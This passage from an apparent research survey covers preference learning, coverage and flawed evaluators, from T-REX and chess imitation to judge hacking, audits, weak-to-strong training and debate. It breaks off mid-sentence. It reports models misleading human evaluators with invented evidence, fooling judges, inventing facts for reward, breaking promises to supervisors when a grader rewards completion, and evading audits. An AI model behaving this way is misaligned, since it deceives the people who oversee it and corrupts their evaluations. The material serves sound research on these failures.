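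Zhang and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes while checking an AI system's claim, and they note that every extra check gives the person another chance to reject a true claim. Suppose a schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and the person checks one at random each time and rejects the schedule if any check fails. If exactly one requirement is violated, the person needs 59 checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. But if the person wrongly fails a met requirement 1% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 59 checks only about 55% of the time.

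The questions must also split into parts that people can judge. Irving and colleagues worry about arguments that combine many lines of evidence, or that use concepts the judge doesn't understand and nobody can formalize. Mathematical proofs are easier to split, but they tend to be unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for the rest.

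The coverage problem can also return during training. If a model produces the decisive argument once in a billion attempts, the judge almost never gets to reward it, and the debaters face the same search problem as any online learner. Lechner and colleagues discuss two earlier papers that give debaters strategies whose average play converges to an equilibrium. Both assume that the debaters have a procedure for searching the space of arguments and that the equilibrium answer is correct.

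Irving and colleagues hope that self-play will make the search easier. At the start, an argument only has to beat those of an equally weak opponent, so the debaters can improve gradually. Self-play has worked in Go, where the rules determine the winner without human judgment.

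## Experiments on learning beyond the data

A learner can do well beyond its data even if nobody can prove that it will. Researchers have tested this with video games, chess and language models, nearly always on tasks where they already had a way to score the results.

### Video games from poor demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to learn good play from bad play. Their method, T-REX, needs a set of recorded attempts ranked from worst to best:

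1. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of play. It trains on thousands of pairs of short clips, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so that clips from better-ranked attempts get higher totals.
2. A new agent practises the game with the network's reward in place of the real score.

For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 attempts by partly trained agents and ranked the attempts by true score. They hid the on-screen score from the network.

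| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero. Two methods that imitate the demonstrations usually did worse than the average demonstration. The T-REX scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three training runs.

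The comparisons were fixed in advance, and the agent's best games were unlike any in them. The network could still score those games because it assigns a reward to each moment of play and adds up the rewards, as in the earlier theorems about recombining steps. The agent could also practise in the real game, so only the reward had to generalize beyond the data.

Brown and colleagues tested the learned rewards on play much better than any demonstration. The predictions were accurate in five games but poor in Q*bert. The agent's very high score in Q*bert came from a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. That success was partly luck, and in Hero a similarly poor reward left the agent with no points.

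A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), needs no human rankings. Its method adds noise to a demonstrator's behaviour and ranks the noisier versions lower. The paper also shows that optimizing the learned reward well is enough to beat the demonstrator if the reward's error is small. But the error has to be small on whatever behaviour the optimization finds, and later experiments showed that this condition fails easily.

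In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), including T-REX's first author, trained reward models on far more data. They used 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, labeled using the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
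|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A reward for moving the spoon further in that direction therefore fits the comparisons about as well as one for bringing it close to the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward was higher for this than for successful feeding, so better optimization would not have helped.

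This is the same mistake as in the earlier example about thoroughness, where a pattern that held throughout the data reversed outside it. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles of the robot's joints, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. But accuracy on unseen pairs did not reliably indicate which rewards were safe to optimize, and some rewards with accuracy above 99% still produced bad policies. T-REX shows that a learner can generalize far beyond a fixed set of comparisons, but these results show that more comparisons from the same source may not reveal when that generalization has failed.

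### Imitating many weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, without using rankings or rewards. Each network saw only games by players rated up to a set ceiling. The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

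The gain came from nearly always choosing the most likely move. A network that samples moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities reproduces the average of its players, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a network can't beat the best player it imitates. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, which removes blunders as long as different players blunder in different ways. According to Stockfish's evaluations, choosing moves this way raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position and by more than five in some.

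Each move chosen this way is common in the data, but a whole game of such moves is extremely rare, as with the 30 two-way choices in the earlier example.

Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed to improve on its players because stronger players' games vary less, so a vote has less to correct. They also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

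In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional facts and trained language models on text by simulated experts who each knew only some of them. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A vote among the experts would usually pick the right answer, because about 20 of them agree on it for a typical question while the wrong answers are scattered. If the other 80 all made the same mistake, the vote would pick that mistake instead.

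Specialists can help correct shared mistakes. When each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those, a model trained on the writing of enough specialists answered almost perfectly.

The model found it harder to combine knowledge from different experts. Some questions required two facts, such as the country where a person was born and that country's capital, when no single expert knew both. The model knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. More varied wording in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. The experiments don't test whether a model can discover skills that none of its sources has, which Abreu and colleagues leave to future work.

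### New comparisons for language models

Kim and colleagues tested their theory that on-policy training improves its own coverage. In the main experiment, a Llama model with eight billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to general chat prompts, and a separate reward model labelled them. They trained one copy with DPO for three rounds on fresh answers, and another for three passes over a fixed set. They measured success with AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length.

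The starting model won 32.0% of these comparisons. Offline training raised this to 41.3%, and on-policy training reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds. The offline model scored slightly higher on some other tests, such as a benchmark of truthfulness (57.2% against 55.5%). In a smaller summarization experiment with five rounds, the offline model stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while the on-policy model kept improving.

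These results fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. In the summarization experiment, Kim and colleagues labelled new pairs for every prompt in each round, so the on-policy model was trained on five times as many labelled pairs as the offline one. Part of its advantage may come from the extra data. A stricter comparison would have trained the offline model on five sets of answers, all drawn from the starting model.

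Fresh data doesn't guarantee steady progress either. REBEL measures each update against the latest policy, so it gradually drifts from the starting model. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, a decline Kim and colleagues had predicted. Their modified version, which corrects for the drift, was still improving in the fifth round, when its win rate reached 44.1%.

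Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the effects of retraining the reward model as well. They used a gold reward model with seven billion parameters in place of people. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on the labels. They then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against that new reward model.

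After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed and turned negative once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between the predicted and gold scores shrank in every round, but the gains were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest, and restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable. When training instead continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimized usually failed to recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its responses becoming less varied. The theorems about on-policy learning also require varied responses, and new comparisons of nearly identical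 responses provide little information.

The first round also shows that training can fail beyond the data, as the bound for fixed data implies, but that the bound is a poor guide to where. A KL divergence of 200 implies a coverage coefficient of at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, so the bound would have stopped guaranteeing anything long before the score collapsed.

### Pessimism far from the data

A pessimistic learner does not have to stay close to its data, though the theorems are commonly taken to mean that it must. Pessimism only requires low scores for policies whose value the data leaves uncertain, and a policy can be far from the data without its value being uncertain. χPO does stay close, by design. In the earlier example, its target policy made no response more than about 11 times as likely as π_ref did, which limits the KL divergence to about 2.4.

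Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward model instead. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, it samples 64 responses and finds the one with the highest predicted reward.
2. It lowers that response's reward relative to a reference response, while keeping the model's predictions of the recorded comparisons accurate.

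The second step can freely lower the score of a response that scores high only because the data barely covers it. But if the response shares the qualities of responses that won many comparisons, lowering its score would make the model fit those comparisons worse. The method therefore allows unfamiliar text when its features are familiar, as in the theorems about shared features.

The PET experiments used summaries of online posts, models with one billion parameters, and another language model as the judge. The reference policy was a model trained to imitate the dataset's summaries.

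| Reward model | KL penalty in policy training | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced terrible summaries, while the pessimistic one produced the best in the table. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward made the results worse. This is good evidence against the claim that pessimism must keep a policy near its data, at least when KL divergence measures the distance.

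The result on the first task is weaker evidence that moving far from the data brings large benefits, because the pessimistic policy beat the ordinary method with its usual penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic policy scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 92.8% for χPO.

A policy can reach a KL divergence of about 114 without writing unusual summaries. For example, it could always write the same 50-token summary of a post, where the reference policy would have chosen each token 10% of the time. The policy in the experiment moved far from the data in exact wording, but the experiment doesn't show whether it moved far in quality or content.

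The policy with a divergence of 114 also has no certificate. It came from reinforcement learning, while Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to policies that choose the best of a fixed number of samples, and compares them only with similar policies that the data covers. The policy's success is therefore an example of the gap between steps 3 and 4 of the argument, because training worked in a case the theorem doesn't address.

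Staying near the starting model also doesn't always keep a model near the data, because developers often train one model on comparisons of another model's responses. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that a small divergence from the starting model then gives too little protection. In their example, the data covers a good response well, but a bad response appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance. However large the dataset is, DPO and several related methods have at least about a 10% chance of producing a policy whose reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. χPO also fails at some settings. This doesn't contradict χPO's theorem, which assumes that the compared responses come from the starting model (π_ref).

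Rashidinejad and Tian's method can learn from well-covered responses even when the starting model rarely gives them. It reduces the influence of labels on poorly covered responses, since those labels could make a good starting model worse. Its largest gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, among several settings, was 13.0 points.

Another way to be pessimistic is to train several models and trust only what they agree on. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. A response's final probability depends on the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, so one policy that overrates a response can't make it likely on its own. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and its theorem again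 covers only comparators that the data represents.

Wolf and colleagues had mixed results with ensembles of reward models from successive rounds. Averaging the models' scores worked about as well as using only the latest model. Ensembles were more useful with larger reward models of 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round, optimizing the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling all the comparisons. Agreement among models also doesn't protect against mistakes in the labels, because models trained on different parts of the same data will all learn a bias that runs through it.

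### When the labels are correct by design

The same score produced the labels and measured success in the main T-REX experiments, the robot tasks, the film reviews and Wolf and colleagues' study. This is a sensible way to study coverage, because mistaken labels can't explain a failure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the reward models trained on its labels, to imitate human preferences too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

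However, the gold model can't be wrong, because its scores define what counts as good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other over many rounds often end up with the same blind spots. A fixed gold model can't reproduce that problem. Kim and colleagues did use different models for labelling and for the final evaluation, which allows for some error in the labels, but two language models may well favour similar responses.

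These experiments therefore provide the most evidence about systems that are better than people can produce. The most direct evidence comes from a version of T-REX that learned from novice human players' attempts, ranked by true score. It clearly beat the best human attempt in three of five games, Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the three chess networks also outplayed everyone they learned from, though many people are rated well above those networks' rating of about 1,500. The language experiments are mostly about going beyond the data, not beyond people. Even Xu and colleagues' best summaries lost to human ones more often than they won.

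The evidence on systems too good for people to judge is only suggestive. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to watch pairs of Atari recordings and say which showed better play. They collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one as the label. These labels were right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

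So a learner can outperform its demonstrations even when many labels are wrong, but most of the labels here were still right. In the earlier example of a convincing wrong answer, people chose the correct response only 38% of the time. Testing that case requires evaluators who reliably favour the worse response and experimenters who know which response is worse. Weak-to-strong experiments come closer to reproducing these conditions.

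## Experiments with flawed and assisted evaluators

Most studies of flawed evaluators use reading comprehension, mathematics and programming tasks, where researchers can hide an answer key from the learner. The evaluator is usually a small language model.

### People who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in three minutes.

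| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

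Later work weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't check an answer against it. The policy received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. In the setting with the general reward model, they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

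The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It shows what can happen when a model is rewarded for persuasive arguments and usually can't find the right answer. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the labels contained almost no information about which answer was right.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured harm through the decisions people made after using an AI assistant in a marketplace. RLHF nearly doubled the harm from paltering (misleading people with true statements), making it the most harmful technique measured. Vague wording became less misleading after RLHF.

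### How far training can fool a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared two explanations of how quickly and thoroughly a model learns to fool its judge: the judge's own skill, and the gap between the judge's ability and the model's. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a fixed judge model rated as correct. The judges had no answer key.

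None of the 12 pairings of model and judge raised accuracy by more than four percentage points. With a three-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the judge's acceptance of its answers rose from 57% to 91%. With one of the smallest judges, accuracy fell to 2% and acceptance rose to about 100%. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

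The judge's skill predicted how thoroughly training fooled it. Wang measured skill as the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its correlation with the final level of fooling was −0.69, compared with −0.30 for the ability gap, and only the correlation with skill was clearly different from zero. Wang had also planned a comparison in which the two explanations predict different results. The three-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the smaller model than a seven-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. Yet training fooled the three-billion-parameter judge after about 26 steps and the other after about 90. (Wang counted a judge as fooled once its acceptance of wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%.)

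Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. In 11 of them, the judge was also at least as large as the model it judged. In the other, the judge was smaller but solved the problems about as well as the model, and the size difference had no apparent effect. These results are a good reason to improve judges, but they don't show what happens when the judge is much less able than the system it supervises.

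Developers can also check some of a reward model's scores against a more reliable evaluator. Wang and colleagues tried this in their rent-seeking experiments, which used two reward models. One, as described earlier, overrated displays of diligence. The other overrated confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws or towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Both also failed to penalize agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave extra reward for it, and such agreement did not increase with training.

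During training, they audited a random share of responses. An audited response received its gold reward, minus a fine if the reward model had overrated it by more than a set amount. They held the product of audit probability and fine size constant, so rarer audits carried heavier fines. A separate pair of judge models then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting model.

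| Audit | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% of responses, heavy fine | 67.2% |
| 20% of responses, light fine | 71.4% |
| Targeted where two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better, probably in part because a few very large fines make training erratic. Targeted audits did best overall, though there was weak evidence that the policy was learning to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit. All of these audits depend on an evaluator that judges correctly. The training runs produced about 307,000 responses, so auditing 20% of them required about 61,000 correct judgments. A larger model can supply those cheaply in an experiment, but careful human experts could not.

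### Models that follow the grader

In these experiments, a policy might learn particular habits that score well, such as writing confident detail. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this general strategy in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

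The two kinds of model behave alike whenever the grader rewards what developers want, so Højmark and colleagues changed the checkpoints' beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

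| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Harmless coding-style choices, such as which kind of loop to use, showed a similar trend. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. That model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

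The results come from unfinished checkpoints of one older model, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Still, they suggest how label errors could do harm on examples very different from the mislabeled ones. A model that has learned to predict its grader could exploit a fault in the grader's judgment on a new kind of task, even if nothing in its training data rewarded that fault. Covering more situations in training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since such a model would score well in those situations too.

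### What strong models learn from weak supervisors

Other experiments find that strong models can do better than the labels they learn from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training large language models on labels from smaller ones. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered. For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct labels, then a strong model that scores 70% after training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap.

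The share of the gap recovered varied greatly between tasks. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, when the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in ability. In reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, it was usually only about 10% and almost never above 20%. The researchers also warned that strong models might copy human errors more readily than small models' errors, because they are trained on so much human writing.

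Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined more closely which errors a student learns. In 814 training runs, they taught models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5.

When the grader's errors had no pattern, the student learned to exploit them only on the training questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the student's training, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, because the student had memorized the ones that earned a reward. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance.

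Errors about a recognizable kind of question spread widely to other questions of that kind. The judge models tended to score correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, somewhat lower than other correct answers. Yue and Vance set each judge's threshold high to teach the students to admit uncertainty, so many of those answers fell below the threshold. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states among a Llama model's 750 training questions. On new questions, the trained model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

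They confirmed the cause by editing a grader's verdicts on those 12 answers and leaving everything else alone.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting all 12 raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem. This fits the theory that students drop errors they can't predict and keep those they can. The students also refused former-state capitals that their own judges would have accepted, 62–95% of them for Llama and 31–58% for Qwen.

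A majority vote of five judges hardly helped. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two student models lost 85% and 95% of the category. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a general formula for how much averaging helps. If J judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging the scores of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. The judges' scores can't reveal an error they all share, just as comparisons can't separate true reward from evaluators' bias.

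### Adding a critic

Debate is meant to help a judge notice errors it would otherwise miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts the early results, which were mixed. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage a question was about. Its advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that debaters had been helping mainly by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains that year on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden from the judges.

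Elasky and colleagues also hid nothing from the judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the solver also argued for its solution. In debate, a critic also took part and could agree or disagree. The researchers report macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions.

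| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |

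A simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Debate helped only when the critic was better at spotting errors than a judge who saw just the problem and the solution. In the successful pairings, judges who read a critique scored within three points of the critic, so debate's gain over answer-only judging roughly equaled the critic's lead over the judge. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no lead, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic was present. The share of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 67–82% under the two forms of consultancy to 16–31% under the two forms of debate.

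In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The judge solved only 66.7% of the problems itself, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. By the weak-to-strong measure, training recovered about 56% of that gap at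 its peak without a critic and about 76% with one. Both percentages are somewhat optimistic, because finding the peaks required an answer key.

The result also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room for valid objections that take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made the judge harder for the solver to exploit and the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with false objections.

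### Whether labels matter more than coverage

In several of these experiments, the labels caused failures that poor coverage can't explain. Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples, so a policy that kept doing so had a coverage coefficient of about 1. Training on the judge's verdicts still made it refuse. Llama lost 50% of the former-state capitals it knew when rejections were random and 89–98% when they followed the judges' patterns, even though it refused equally often overall. Correcting the labels also helped in other experiments. Wang's larger model gained 5.4 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, but had no detectable gain with any judge. Kenton and colleagues' solver also did best when trained on correct answers.

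But correct labels are often not enough. The robot experiments described earlier used labels from the true reward, and the robots still learned to do the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues also trained their reward models on labels from the gold reward, and more data helped. When they chose the best of 64 responses by predicted reward, the share of the apparent gain that wasn't real fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

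Correct labels also can't reward an answer that the model never gives. Wang's smaller model made no detectable progress even when correct answers earned the reward. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the main limit was what the students could already produce. With a grader that knew the answers, they gained only about one extra correct answer per hundred new questions. Rewarding a student for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers worked about as well and required no labels.

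The evidence suggests that collecting more data can often reduce errors caused by missing data, but that more labels from the same evaluators don't remove a mistake they consistently make about a recognizable kind of response. Such mistakes become a more serious limit than missing data if a system produces good responses often enough to learn from but people can't recognize them. The evidence doesn't show that incorrect labels generally limit preference training more than poor coverage does.

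None of these experiments varied coverage and label errors independently. A direct test could use programming problems with full test suites, taking the share of tests passed as the true reward. Researchers would build three datasets of 20,000 comparisons each, in which fully correct programs make up 1/2, 1/20 or 1/500 of the responses. A policy that gives only the correct programs, in their original proportions, would then have a coverage coefficient of 2, 20 or 500. They would label each dataset in three ways: correctly, with a random 20% of labels reversed, and with the same number reversed, all in favour of one recognizable kind of faulty program, such as programs that hide their errors. They would train a model on each of the nine labelled datasets, using the same method, and run the full tests on the programs it writes.

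Repeating the experiment with ten times as many comparisons would help separate the causes. Poor coverage should do less damage with more data. Random errors should matter little. Reversing 20% of labels shrinks the average preference for the better response to 60% of its size, and about 2.8 times as many comparisons make up for that. Patterned errors should do at least as much damage as before.

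Even with this test, researchers couldn't tell which limit matters more in practice unless they knew where real preference data falls on the grid. They can estimate how rare good responses are by sampling from the model. It is harder to measure how often evaluators consistently favour a faulty kind of response, because that requires correct verdicts on the questions evaluators get wrong.

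## Results from systems trained on machine-checkable rewards

On some tasks, a program can easily and correctly judge answers, even ones that no person could judge. A proof checker tests every step of a proof, and a test suite runs code and compares the output with the expected output. Developers who train on these judgments don't need people to compare responses, so the argument about preference coverage doesn't apply to what the program checks. But the model still has to produce acceptable answers before it can learn from them, and people still have to decide what the program should accept.

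### Generate, check, reinforce

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey this kind of training, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy makes a group of attempts at one task, say eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
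3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The method limits the size of each update and adds a KL penalty.

If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The advantage is about 2.65 for the passing attempt and −0.38 for each failure. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal.

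With machine-checkable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts, so no dataset has to contain a correct answer. But some of those attempts have to be correct. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and works in groups of 64, about 6% of groups contain a success. If it succeeds once in a million, only about one group in 15,600 does. Poor coverage by the starting model therefore increases the computation that training needs.

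Training on easier tasks can reduce the number of attempts a model needs to solve a harder one. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently. It completes the proof about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on shorter proofs raises the rate for each step to 80%, the model completes the long proof about once in nine attempts, even if it never completed a proof that long during training. This works only if the long proof needs the same kinds of steps as the short ones.

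Preference data has an advantage when success is very rare, because people can recognise partial progress, while a pass-or-fail checker scores every failure as 0. Developers can measure some of that progress automatically by rewarding the share of tests passed or each lemma proved.

Checkers also differ in what people have to know beforehand. In the common set-up that Yang and colleagues describe, a program compares the model's answer with a supplied one or runs supplied tests, so somebody usually has to have solved the problem already. A proof checker needs only a precise statement of the problem, so it works just as well on problems that nobody has solved.

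Machine checking also offers a different kind of guarantee. The guarantee for a pessimistic method applies to a policy's average reward and depends on coverage, whereas a proof accepted by a sound checker is correct however the model found it and however rarely π_ref would have written it. A system that releases only such proofs can fail on a hard problem only by returning no proof.

### Results beyond earlier human work

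Three results from 2026 show what training on machine-checkable rewards makes possible. The simplest to check is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that use only polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches volume near a point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) explains that the function has an inverse near every point exactly when this determinant is never zero. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the whole function has a polynomial inverse.

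Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July 2026 that the conjecture was false. He had used the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Baez (2026) writes out the function:

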